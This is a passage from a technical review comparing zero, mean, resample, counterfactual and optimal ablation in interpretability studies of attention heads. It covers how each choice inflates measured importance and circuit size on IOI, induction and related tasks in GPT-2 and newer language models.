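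Some details of the set-up affect the comparison. Zero ablation left the first position intact, so it was gentler than the usual version. Mean ablation used averages over 20,000 prompts, computed separately for each token position. Prompts vary in length, and if only one prompt reached the last position, the average there would be that prompt's own activation. To prevent this, all positions from the length of the shortest prompt onwards shared one pooled average. The counterfactual mean was computed the same way on prompts with unrelated names, so it is not quite the template-by-template method of Wang and colleagues.

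| Method | Mean loss gap | Zero's mean gap as a multiple of this one | Optimal gap as a share of this one (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 1 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 1.04 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 1.42 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 1.44 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 1.97 | 88.9% | 1 |
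| Optimal | 0.0035 | 16.7 | 100% | 0.907 |

Suppose the intact model gives the right name a probability of 50%, close to the 49% that Wang and colleagues measured. If an ablation lowers this to 33% and raises the probability of every other word in proportion, the gap is about 0.058, the average for zero ablation. A fall to 46% gives a gap of about 0.0035, the average for optimal ablation.

### Inflated compared with what?

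Zero ablation makes the average component look 1.04 to 17 times as important as other methods do, depending on which method it is compared with.

Comparing zero ablation with mean ablation is the cleanest test of the missing-constant problem. Both methods insert a value that carries no information about the particular prompt, so zero ablation's extra 0.0179 must come from the choice of value. This is 31% of zero ablation's average gap, and it is a conservative estimate of the inflation because inserting the mean can also disrupt later layers.

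Compared with counterfactual ablation, zero ablation appears to inflate the importance of single heads by about a factor of two. Li and Janson regard counterfactual ablation as probably the best of the earlier measures of deletion, because a counterfactual prompt shares most of its words with the original and so rarely produces contradictory signals. But counterfactual ablation removes only part of a head's information, so some of the twofold difference may come from information that only zero ablation deletes.

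The factor of 17 needs the most care because optimal ablation gives the smallest gap by construction, so every other input-independent method looks inflated beside it. By the same standard, mean ablation exaggerates importance about 12 times, and even counterfactual ablation does so about 8 times. Li and Janson accept this implication and conclude that spoofing dominates the measurements from earlier methods. Their conclusion follows if the best constant is the right replacement for a missing component. They acknowledge a reason to doubt this, since an optimised constant may bring out mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task.

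Resample ablation did almost as much damage on average as zero ablation, even though it only inserts outputs that the head really produces. A large gap therefore doesn't require an unnatural head output, which weakens the claim that zeros are especially harmful.

Resampling has its own problems on this task, though. It often inserts a specific wrong name. In Li and Janson's implementation, it also copies outputs position by position from a prompt that may follow a different template, so an output computed at a verb can end up at a name. The tie may therefore arise more because resampling is harsh here than because zero ablation is mild.

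### The average component and the typical one

Zero ablation looks clearly worse than resampling on a typical component, even though their averages differ by only 4%. For the median component, the optimal gap is 11.1% of the zero gap, so the zero gap is about nine times the optimal one. The resampling gap is between five and six times the optimal one, and the mean ablation gap is three times.

The average gap under counterfactual ablation is about eight times the average under optimal ablation, but on the median component the optimal gap is 88.9% of the counterfactual one. A small number of components with very large gaps must therefore dominate the averages.

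Those components may not be heads. The published averages pool the 144 heads with the 12 MLP layers, and one MLP layer could account for much of the difference between methods. The gaps under zero and resample ablation differ by a total of only 0.39 over all 156 components, and those under zero and mean ablation by 2.8. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did IOI well after they knocked out any single MLP layer except the first, which makes the first MLP layer an obvious candidate.

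For example, if the MLP layers had an average gap of 0.5 under zero ablation, the heads' average gap would be 0.022, not 0.058. The ratio of zero to mean ablation for heads alone could then be well above or below 1.44.

The median ratios are safer because removing 12 of the 156 components moves the median by at most six places in the ordered list. The ninefold figure therefore probably holds roughly for heads as well. However, it is a ratio between gaps that are often tiny. A head whose gap rises from 0.0001 to 0.0009 shows ninefold inflation, but researchers would not call that head important in either case.

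### Zero ablation also changes the ranking

Li and Janson's rank correlations suggest that zero ablation changes the order of the heads' importance, which multiplying every head's importance by the same factor would not do. They correlate each method's ranking of the 156 components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Mean, resample and counterfactual mean ablation all score about 0.83, but zero ablation scores 0.590.

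If these are Spearman correlations, the usual kind, they imply that a component's rank under zero ablation differs from its rank under counterfactual ablation by about 41 places (root mean square). The difference is 27 places for mean ablation and would be 64 for a random ordering.

A method can disagree with counterfactual ablation without being wrong. Counterfactual ablation keeps the sentence structure, so a head that only tracks structure should look unimportant under it but may look important under a method that removes everything. However, mean and resample ablation also remove everything, and they agree with the counterfactual ranking much better, so the additional disagreement under zero ablation must come from the value it inserts. One likely cause is that heads differ in the size of their constant $\mu$. A head with a large constant and little variation between prompts would rank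 higher under zero ablation without contributing much to the choice between "Mary" and "John".

The 0.590 is limited evidence because rank correlation gives every component equal weight. Most components have little effect on IOI, so much of the reordering may be among unimportant heads. Correlating the logarithms of the gaps gives a similar result (0.626 for zero, 0.831 for mean), but this is also sensitive to small values. The number of top-ten heads that the methods share would be more useful, but the published tables don't include it.

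The disagreement is unlikely to come from too little data. On a copying task in GPT-2 small, Huang ranked all 144 heads by zero ablation on separate sets of prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.974 between the rankings. A zero-ablation ranking can therefore be highly repeatable and still differ from another method's ranking. If this also holds on IOI, the noise that Wang and colleagues complained of was probably not sampling noise, and may instead have been scattered heads that seemed important but had no clear role in the task.

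Huang also tested the faulty implementation that overwrites a slice of the attention block's final output. Its ranking of heads had a correlation of only 0.110 with the correct one, and the two rankings shared none of their top five heads. An error like this distorts a ranking more than any choice of replacement value in Li and Janson's comparison, so when two papers report conflicting zero-ablation results, the cause may be a difference in their code.

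### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No published repeat of the six-way comparison appears to report IOI heads separately. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test, which uses only heads, in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, a paper about finding the eight backup name movers in GPT-2 small. As a baseline, they ablated each head on its own in the intact model and ranked the heads by how much the output changed. They then calculated how often a backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

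| Replacement in the single-head ablation | Score for ranking backup heads above others |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 |
| Resample | 0.691 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.699 |
| Mean | 0.753 |

Zero ablation did worst, as Li and Janson's rank correlations suggested it would, and this time no MLP layers were involved. The test is narrow, though, because it covers the positions of only eight heads. Those heads mostly act as backups for the regular name movers, so it isn't obvious how high an accurate measure of importance should rank them. They do contribute a combined 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model, by Gong and colleagues' measurement, so a score somewhat above chance is reasonable. The comparison doesn't measure how much zero ablation inflates the size of an effect.

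Studies of IOI still use different ablation methods. *ObserverBench* (2026), which tests whether estimates of a head group's effect help in choosing which heads to ablate, replaces head outputs with averages from prompts of the same template, as Wang and colleagues did. Gong and colleagues use zero ablation for their main single-head baseline but mean ablation when they test a whole circuit.

GPT-2 may be an unusually bad model for zero ablation. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares zero and mean ablation of individual units, not heads, in seven language models. It uses a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. For each grammatical phenomenon, it ablates the 1% of units that respond most to the contrast between the paired sentences and measures the drop in accuracy. The drops from zero and mean ablation correlated at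 0.988 to 0.999 in five models (Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral), 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2.

The paper links this pattern to the size of the mean activations. In the five models where the methods agree, the means are around 0.0001 or smaller, so replacing a unit with its mean is almost the same as replacing it with zero. In GPT-2, the means often differ significantly from zero. This explanation fits the small gap between zero and mean ablation that *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* found for five heads in Llama-3.1-8B.

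The syntax study describes its replacement value as the mean over the activations of all units in all layers, which may be a single pooled number rather than a separate mean for each unit. Large positive and negative means in different units would cancel in a pooled average. If the pooled value were near zero, zero and mean ablation would agree even if zero were an abnormal value for individual units. The contrast between GPT-2 and the newer models is a good reason not to assume that the IOI results carry over to the newer ones, but testing whether they do would require comparing the two methods on heads, with a separate mean for each head.

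## Does zero ablation make circuits larger than they need to be?

The results so far mostly come from ablating one component at a time. To find a circuit, researchers instead ablate most of the model and look for the smallest set of heads that still does the task. Zero ablation should make that set too large, because zeroing the other heads also removes every constant they added. If later layers depend on one of those constants, the only way to restore it is to keep the head that writes it. That head then counts as part of the circuit, even if its output is identical on every prompt.

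### A five-head example

Suppose a model has five heads, A to E. A later neuron adds up what the first four write along one direction, subtracts 6, and outputs the result if it is positive:

$$\text{output} = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b + c + d - 6)$$

Head A writes $+2$ when the answer is "Mary" and $-2$ when the answer is "John". Heads B, C and D always write 4, 3 and 1. Head E writes in a direction that the neuron doesn't read. In the intact model, the neuron outputs 4 for "Mary" and 0 for "John", and the model uses this difference of 4 to choose the name.

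| Heads kept | Contrast, others mean-ablated | Contrast, others zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A | 4 | 0 |
| A, B | 4 | 0 |
| A, B, D | 4 | 1 |
| A, B, C | 4 | 3 |
| A, B, C, D | 4 | 4 |

Under mean ablation, keeping A alone is enough because the neuron still receives 4, 3 and 1 from the averages of the other heads. Under zero ablation, keeping A alone preserves none of the original contrast, because a total of 2 never reaches the threshold of 6. Preserving three-quarters of the contrast requires A, B and C, and preserving all of it requires D as well. Both methods discard E. Zero ablation therefore turns a one-head circuit into a circuit of three or four heads, and the extra heads carry no information about which name is right.

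The one-head circuit does have a hidden cost, because it depends on stored constants from three heads that nobody counts as part of it.

Testing heads one at a time can make the circuit even larger. Suppose two more heads always write $+5$ and $-5$ along the same direction. Zeroing both would change nothing, but zeroing only one would shift the total by 5. A search that tests each head separately and counts any change in the neuron's output as damage would therefore keep both.

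### How many components each method keeps

The most direct test is in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, which cuts GPT-2 small down to the parts that one task needs. It uses three tasks:

- predicting the last letter of an acronym, as in "The Chief Executive Officer (CE", where the answer is "O";
- IOI;
- greater-than, where the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

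The algorithm starts from the intact model and works backwards from the last layer. It temporarily ablates each component and measures the increase in KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. If the increase is below a threshold $\alpha$, it removes the component permanently. With zero ablation, it just deletes the component, while with mean ablation it also adds the component's average output to the layer as a fixed bias.

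On the acronym task, zero ablation could shrink the model by at most about 20% before accuracy collapsed. Mean ablation shrank it by 33%, to two heads and all 12 MLPs, with 100% accuracy on the validation set. When the search could also remove MLPs, mean ablation shrank the model by 66%, to three heads and six MLPs, with 83.6% accuracy.

The paper doesn't report how many heads the 20% cut removed, but its parameter formulas allow an estimate. Excluding embeddings, as the paper does, the 144 heads hold a third of the parameters, or about 0.23% each. If the whole 20% came from heads, the search with zero ablation removed about 86 of them and kept about 58, nearly 30 times as many as mean ablation needed on this task.

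For the other two tasks, the paper gives exact results only for mean ablation. These results are averages over five runs, and the head counts in the table are calculated from the size reductions.

| Task | Accuracy, all MLPs kept | Size reduction | Heads kept | Accuracy, MLPs also pruned | Size reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acronyms | 99.9% | 32.9% | 2 | 78.6% | 63.7% |
| IOI | 100% | 28.7% | about 20 | 96.5% | 72.3% |
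| Greater-than | 100% | 32.7% | 3 | 99.8% | 82.8% |

The paper draws the same conclusion on IOI and greater-than as on acronyms: at the same threshold, mean ablation gave smaller models, and the zero-ablation results varied more between runs. The size difference is partly a result of using the same threshold, because zeroing a component usually raises the KL divergence more than mean-ablating it does, so more components exceed any given threshold. The acronym result is convincing because it compares model sizes at equal accuracy, which is fairer.

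Accuracy can also be misleading. On the greater-than task, zero ablation with MLP pruning reached 100% accuracy when the search had removed nearly the whole model. The paper's explanation is that what was left of the model probably answered "99" every time, which is always a valid end year.

Some of the size difference may also arise because mean ablation makes circuits too small. The averages come from prompts for the task, and each task uses a single template. The IOI template is "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]", so the right answer is always the second name. A head that marks the first name's position as one to avoid would write much the same signal on every prompt. Its average preserves that signal, so the search can discard the head without losing the answer. The IOI model in the table kept only 57% of the heads in the manually identified circuit. The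 paper suggests that average outputs can stand in for some of the missing heads.

A second size comparison uses a different algorithm, ACDC, which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. ACDC removes individual connections ("edges") between components. Ablating an edge changes only what one later component receives from one earlier component. ACDC also works backwards from the output and permanently removes any edge whose ablation worsens the chosen metric by less than a threshold. By default, it uses a form of counterfactual ablation, replacing the edge's activation with the one from a corrupted prompt that doesn't pose the task, such as an IOI sentence with three unrelated names.

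Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC both ways on a four-layer model without MLPs that predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. They used the same threshold each time and scored circuits by logit difference.

| | Edges | KL divergence from the full model | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Circuit found with corrupted activations | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
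| Circuit found with zeros | 177 | 3.35 | −2.90 |

The circuit found with zeros was 81% larger and much worse, since its negative logit difference means it favoured wrong names on average. Lowering the threshold until it performed as well as the other circuit would presumably have added more edges. This result comes from one threshold on one very small model, but it agrees with the acronym result.

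### What the extra components do

In the five-head example, the extra heads supply only fixed offsets. Real components can also supply information that the task needs but that is the same on every prompt, and zero ablation deletes this information along with the offsets.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* isolates this second case in a model whose algorithm is known exactly. A program called Tracr compiles a short piece of code into a transformer's weights, with no training. The compiled X-Proportion model outputs, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input a, x, b, x, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The model has two layers with one head each, but uses only the first MLP and the second head.

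One edge runs directly from the input embedding to that head, and the model uses only the token positions it carries. The third token is in third place in every input, so resampling replaces the positional signal with an identical one, and a search can discard the edge without hurting performance. Zeroing the edge removes that signal, so the circuit has to include the edge. The "correct" circuit is therefore larger under zero ablation than under resampling, even though the model and inputs are the same.

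This explains a puzzling result in the ACDC work. Conmy and colleagues had counted the positional edge as part of the true circuit, and ACDC recovered that circuit perfectly with zero ablation but not with corrupted activations. When the later paper rescored the resampling searches against the circuit that resampling requires, ACDC and two rival algorithms all recovered it perfectly, so the apparent errors came from the reference circuit, not the algorithms.

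The extra edge in X-Proportion is necessary because the model couldn't compute the right fractions without each token's position. The circuit with this edge is larger than it needs to be only if the aim was to explain what varies between inputs.

Something similar may have happened on the acronym task. Earlier work on that circuit had found that it gets some positional information from heads in lower layers that the researchers hadn't included in it. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* suggests that zero ablation keeps supporting heads like these, and mean ablation doesn't need to. All the acronym prompts share a template, so the positions of the letters never change. If this is right, some of the extra heads would matter again once the template changed, whereas heads that supply only an offset would still carry no information.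 We can't tell from the circuit's size how many of each it contains.

### Overlap with published circuits

Conmy and colleagues mainly evaluated ACDC by checking whether it found the circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. They varied the threshold and recorded what fraction of the published edges ACDC kept and what fraction of the other edges it kept by mistake. They combined these rates into a score where 1 is perfect and a random ordering of the edges would get 0.5.

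| Task | Corrupted activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.539 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.906 |
| X-Proportion (compiled) | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| List reversal (compiled) | 0.200 | 1.000 |

On the three tasks that use trained models, zero ablation made ACDC worse at finding the published circuit, and on IOI it did barely better than chance. A second algorithm, subnetwork probing, uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep. Zero ablation lowered its score even more, from 0.823 to 0.486 on IOI and from 0.806 to 0.163 on greater-than.

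On greater-than, ACDC identified components almost as well with zero ablation as with corrupted activations, scoring 0.887 against 0.890, so zero ablation mainly worsened its choice of connections between components. On IOI, the score for components also fell, from 0.880 to 0.458.

These scores are weaker evidence of inflation than they may seem. A low score means the search ranked the wrong edges highly, which can happen in a circuit of any size. Conmy and colleagues don't report how many edges ACDC needed on IOI with zero ablation. Comparing against the published circuits also favours mean and resample ablation, because researchers used those methods to find them. If zero ablation requires a different circuit, as it does in X-Proportion, a search that correctly found that circuit would still score lower.

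A third algorithm, head importance scoring, seems unaffected by the choice of ablation method. It uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each component, and seven of its eight edge-level scores are identical to three decimal places under the two methods. This match is hard to explain, because the formula multiplies the gradient by the whole activation for zero ablation, but by the difference between the original and corrupted activations for the other method. The matching scores are therefore not good evidence that the ranking is robust.

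### On induction, zeros did better

Conmy and colleagues also ran the searches on induction, in a model with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. They used 40 passages of 300 tokens of web text and measured the KL divergence only where the model could predict a token by continuing an earlier pattern. This time there was no published circuit to match, so they compared how closely circuits of a given size reproduced the full model.

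All three algorithms generally found circuits with lower loss when they used zeros than when they used corrupted activations. A researcher could therefore have reached a given level of performance with fewer edges by using zeros, the opposite of what the five-head example predicts. At one illustrated threshold, both methods found the same two induction heads and the same previous-token head, which are the core of the mechanism.

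Conmy and colleagues call the result unclear. They tentatively suggest that some components work against the task, as the negative name movers do on IOI, and that zeros disrupt these more. Li and Janson's idea of spoofing suggests another explanation. An activation from a different passage can promote a specific wrong token, and a search may have to keep a head just to prevent this, whereas a zero doesn't directly promote any token. The five-head example doesn't rule this out, because it compares zero with the mean, which also avoids inserting one particular wrong answer.

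A control experiment suggests that the advantage has little to do with induction. Conmy and colleagues repeated the searches on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, and zeros again gave lower loss. Head importance scoring and subnetwork probing with zeros could both find circuits that reduced the loss in this scrambled network. Conmy and colleagues take this as a sign that these methods are somewhat prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

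### The missing measurement on IOI

No published test appears to measure how much zero ablation enlarges the IOI circuit. Li and Janson compare circuits found with mean, resample, counterfactual and optimal ablation, but not zero ablation. Optimal ablation, which inserts the constant that increases loss the least, produced smaller circuits with lower loss than the earlier methods. This supports the idea that a search can discard more of the model when the replacement is less disruptive. Zero ablation had the largest average loss gap in their tests of single components, so one would expect it to give the largest circuits. But effects on single components don't simply add up when a search removes hundreds of connections, and the induction result is a reason not to assume that they do.

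*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* tests the IOI circuit itself, also without zeros. It starts from the 87% faithfulness that Wang and colleagues reported and changes one choice at a time:

- **Nodes or edges.** Wang and colleagues described connections between heads but tested the circuit by ablating whole heads. Ablating the edges outside the circuit gave substantially higher scores. With the token positions that Wang and colleagues specified, the median was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit separated the two names more strongly than the full model.
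- **Mean or resample.** Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation. The difference was statistically significant for heads but not for edges.
- **Token positions.** Scores fell when the test ignored the specified positions and treated each head or edge as in or out of the circuit everywhere.
- **Size of the average.** Faithfulness rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template.

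The score also depends on whether one averages across prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Wang and colleagues average first and then divide, which gives $2.5/2.5 = 100\%$. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Dividing first also produced substantially higher percentages on the real IOI data. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

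These results leave open how zeros would change the 87%, and they show that it would be hard to find out by comparing papers. If one paper tested the circuit with zeros and found 50%, the drop could come from the zeros or from any of these other choices. The comparison has to use the same code and prompts and change only the replacement value. Measuring how much zero ablation enlarges circuits would also require searching for a new circuit under each method, because a lower score for the original 26 heads doesn't show how many more heads are needed.

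### When the size of the circuit is fixed in advance

Some researchers use zero ablation only after choosing the circuit by other means. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, asked whether circuits are consistent (the same parts recur across examples of a task) and specific (removing them hurts performance on that task more than on others). They covered six tasks, including IOI, and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

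They scored components with two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and in their main setting kept the top 10% for each example. The task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of the examples. They built one set of circuits from heads and whole MLPs, and another from single MLP neurons. Then they zeroed each circuit and measured the fall in accuracy.

Circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent but hardly specific, while the reverse was true of circuits of neurons. Li and Subramani repeated the ablations, replacing each component's activation with its average over corrupted prompts. In the table, necessity is the extra accuracy lost by ablating the circuit instead of a random set of components of the same number and type, as a share of the intact model's accuracy. The specificity gap is how many more percentage points of accuracy a task loses when its own circuit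 is ablated than when another task's circuit is.

| Circuit | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLPs, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The conclusions about necessity and specificity held under mean ablation. For heads and MLPs, the accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97. The largest change was in the two Llama models, where the necessity of RelP's neuron circuits fell from about 0.49 to between 0.36 and 0.39. The finding about consistency could not be affected by the switch, because it depends on which parts score highly across examples and involves no zeroing.

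This is good evidence that a study can use zeros without getting its main comparisons wrong, but it doesn't test whether zeros inflate circuits. Li and Subramani ablated the circuit and left the complement running, and the 10% cut-off limited the circuit's size before any zeroing. Both of their measures also subtract one ablation's damage from another's, so damage that zeros do whichever components are ablated would largely cancel out. A high correlation doesn't rule out uniform inflation either, since doubling every loss would leave the correlation unchanged.

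Heads also made up little of many of these circuits. Under EAP-IG, MLPs made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits in the two Gemma models. In the base Llama model, 17 components were in the circuits for all six tasks, and only three were heads. One of those three sends 7.9 times as much attention to the beginning-of-text token as to the body of the prompt, much like the resting heads described earlier. A search based on zero ablation might keep such a head in every circuit because it supplies a constant. EAP-IG must have selected this head for another reason, because it scores components by how their outputs differ between a normal and a corrupted prompt, and a head with a constant output would score zero.

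## What do the induction-head studies show?

Researchers have ablated induction heads in far more models than they have tested on IOI, from two-layer networks to one with 20 billion parameters. These studies show much less inflation. Only one gives figures for both zero and mean ablation of the same induction heads across a range of tasks, and it found that the two did about equal damage. But that study used newer models whose heads probably write small constants, and nobody seems to have published the same comparison for GPT-2's induction heads.

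### Zeroing a head without redirecting later attention

Olsson and colleagues ran the earliest large set of ablations, more than 50,000 on small models at different stages of training. They wanted to know whether induction heads explain in-context learning, meaning that a model predicts later tokens better because it has more text to draw on. They scored in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, so a more negative score means more of it.

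In these small models, Olsson and colleagues used the pattern-preserving version of zero ablation, which makes later heads attend exactly where they attended in the intact model. This stops a missing constant from changing attention patterns, but the constant can still affect MLP thresholds and layer normalisation. In a model without MLPs, only normalisation is left. With the attention weights $A_{ij}$ fixed, each later head just computes a weighted sum. If the ablated head used to add $h_j$ to the stream at position $j$, zeroing it removes

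$$W_O W_V \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, h_j$$

from the later head's output at position $i$, apart from any rescaling by normalisation.

Removing the constant can still worsen predictions because the constant contributes directly to the logits. For example, if it lowers the scores of rare words on every prompt, removing it could make predictions worse everywhere. The in-context learning score partly controls for this because it compares losses at two positions. If the intact model's losses are 3.4 on the 50th token and 3.0 on the 500th, the score is −0.4. General damage of 0.2 raises the losses to 3.6 and 3.2, and the score stays at −0.4. If the model instead loses its ability to use distant text, the losses might be 3.4 and 3.4, for a score of 0. General damage that differs between the two positions would still change the score.

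These are unusually good conditions for zero ablation. Olsson and colleagues concluded that almost all the in-context learning in small attention-only models comes from induction heads, and unfamiliar activations probably contributed little to that result. They call the evidence for models with MLPs only suggestive, and they had no ablations for their full-scale models. They are cautious because in-context learning could also arise from interactions between heads and MLPs, and because heads that do similar work can mask each other's importance. Neither reason concerns the use of zero as the replacement value. Their ablations also don't compare zero with any other replacement value, so they can't show how much zero ablation inflates the measured effects.

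Freezing the attention patterns makes a previous-token head look unimportant. The head matters mainly because it helps the induction head find the right position, and an induction head that keeps its recorded pattern still attends to that position after the previous-token head is zeroed. Freezing also combines attention patterns from one run with values from another, which the model would never do by itself.

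An inflated ablation loss can also make an explanation of a head look better than it is. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes replacing an induction head's attention with a simple rule that attends to the first token and to exact matches. This recovered about 65% of the loss caused by ablating the head. Scherlis doesn't say what value replaced the head's output in the ablation. If it was zero, and half the loss came from removing a constant, the rule would restore that half automatically, because the head would still write its constant. The rule would then need to reproduce only 30% of the head's real work to reach 65%, since $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.65$.

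### Zeros and means in the same heads

The most useful comparison is in the appendix of Crosbie and Shutova (2024), *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, which mostly uses mean ablation. The paper studies few-shot learning, where the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new case. In one task, the model sees strings of letters labelled "Foo" if they follow a pattern such as A B A B and "Bar" if they don't, and then has to label another string.

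Crosbie and Shutova tested Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In each model, they ranked all heads by prefix matching on repeated random tokens and ablated the top 1% and the top 3%, which is about 10 and 31 heads in Llama and 23 and 69 in InternLM2. In the appendix, they repeated the experiments on the same heads using zero ablation. They zeroed each head's slice of the output projection, which removes only that head's contribution.

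They also tried a more selective intervention called attention knockout. It leaves the head running but stops it from attending to tokens that followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt, so it has to attend elsewhere. The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, across 12 combinations of task and number of examples, calculated from their results.

| Heads ablated | Mean | Zero | Induction pattern blocked |
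|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, top 1% | 14.7 | 14.4 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, top 3% | 28.9 | 25.3 | 23.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, top 1% | 8.3 | 8.0 | 10.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, top 3% | 14.5 | 16.2 | 20.4 |

Zero ablation did slightly less damage than mean ablation in three of the four rows. With the top 3% ablated, it did less damage in 10 of the 12 Llama settings but more in 9 of the 12 InternLM2 settings, so neither method consistently did more damage.

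The Llama averages understate the difference between the methods, because many of the scores with the top 3% ablated are close to the 50% that guessing would give. On two word-pair tasks with ten examples, where accuracy stayed well above chance, mean ablation lowered accuracy by 30.0 and 32.2 points and zero ablation by 20.2 and 22.2, so zero ablation reduced the measured effect of the heads rather than inflating it. The difference was in the same direction but small on three ordinary classification tasks with meaningless labels, where zero ablation lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 2.1 points less than mean ablation at both ablation levels in Llama.

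One explanation is that these means were a poor fit for the prompts. Crosbie and Shutova computed them on long samples of ordinary English and then inserted them into lists of letters and word pairs. An induction head's average output on prose may be quite unlike any of its outputs on such a list. Zero and mean ablation could therefore have tied because both did some extra damage.

The zeros don't seem to have done much general harm, though. Zeroing a random 3% of Llama's heads reduced accuracy by 1.5 points on average, while zeroing the induction heads reduced it by 25.3. Mean-ablating random heads reduced accuracy by 5.5 points, but that isn't directly comparable with the 1.5-point drop because Crosbie and Shutova chose the random heads differently. They drew them from the same layers as the induction heads for mean ablation, and from any layer except the last for zero ablation.

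The knockout column also shows that an active head can do more harm than a zeroed one. In InternLM2, forcing the induction heads to attend elsewhere reduced accuracy more than zeroing them did. This fits Li and Janson's idea of spoofing, because a head that attends to the wrong place writes information about the wrong token instead of writing nothing, as a zeroed head does.

Both models use an architecture based on the original Llama, so their heads probably write small constants. The result fits the earlier findings on maths heads in Llama-3.1-8B and on single units in several newer models, so we can't learn much about GPT-2 from it.

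### When "mean ablation" means something else

Zero ablation appears more harmful in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave models a list of 500 random common words, then repeated one word from the middle of the list. A model that relies on induction should predict the word that followed it in the list. They ablated up to 300 heads in four model families with 7 to 9 billion parameters, starting with the heads with the highest induction scores. Both zero and "mean" ablation made the correct word less likely, and zero ablation had the larger effect.

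Bajaj and colleagues use the term "mean ablation" differently from this report. They replaced a head's attention scores with their average, so the head attended equally to every position. Its output was then a blend of the whole prompt, which still varied between prompts. In this task, the blend could still carry useful information, because a copying head that attends equally to 500 words may slightly promote all of them, including the right answer, over the rest of the vocabulary. A zeroed head promotes nothing, so zero ablation could have the larger effect simply because it removes more information.

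The paper's random-head controls are also hard to interpret. In the base version of Gemma-2-9b, the intact model gave the right word a probability of 7.1%. Zeroing 100 induction heads reduced this to 0.2%, but zeroing 100 other heads also reduced it, to 0.5%, which looks like general disruption. In the base Llama model, zeroing 100 other heads raised the probability from 0.10% to 0.93%. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some of these heads normally work against induction.

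The random-head controls may also be flawed. In three of the four base models, the reported probability for 150 random heads matches the one for 250 to five decimal places, and the value for 200 is identical to the one for 300. These matches would be unlikely if each condition really zeroed a different number of heads.

### Does the ranking against function-vector heads change?

The choice of replacement values could matter even if it has little effect on average, because it might change which kind of head looks more important. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function vector is a compact signal for a task, such as "give the opposite of this word". To find the heads that carry it, researchers average a head's output over correct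 prompts for one task and insert the result into prompts with shuffled answers. If this raises the probability of the right answer, the head gets a high function-vector score.

Yin and Steinhardt used mean ablation for their main results to avoid the off-distribution effects of zeros. Ablating function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than ablating induction heads, and the gap grew with model size. Some heads score highly as both types, so they also ablated induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this hurt accuracy about as little as ablating random heads.

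They then repeated the ablations with two other replacements, a zero vector and the output of a different, randomly chosen head. They report that their findings hold with all three methods, so function-vector heads remain more important than induction heads. They present the repeated results as accuracy curves without a table of values, so these are better evidence about the ranking than about how much zeros inflate any measured effects. If zeros added similar damage to both groups, the ranking would stay the same.

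The random replacement differs from resample ablation because it uses the output of a different head. That output may be a vector the ablated head would never produce, and it may carry real information about the current prompt. The ranking seems to hold even with this odd substitution.

The choice of average matters a great deal for mean ablation of function-vector heads because, by definition, their average output over prompts for a single task contains their useful signal. Replacing a head's output with its mean for that task would preserve the signal and make the head look unimportant. Yin and Steinhardt averaged over their whole set of tasks, which blends the signals together. Zero ablation avoids this choice because it removes the signal regardless of the other prompts.

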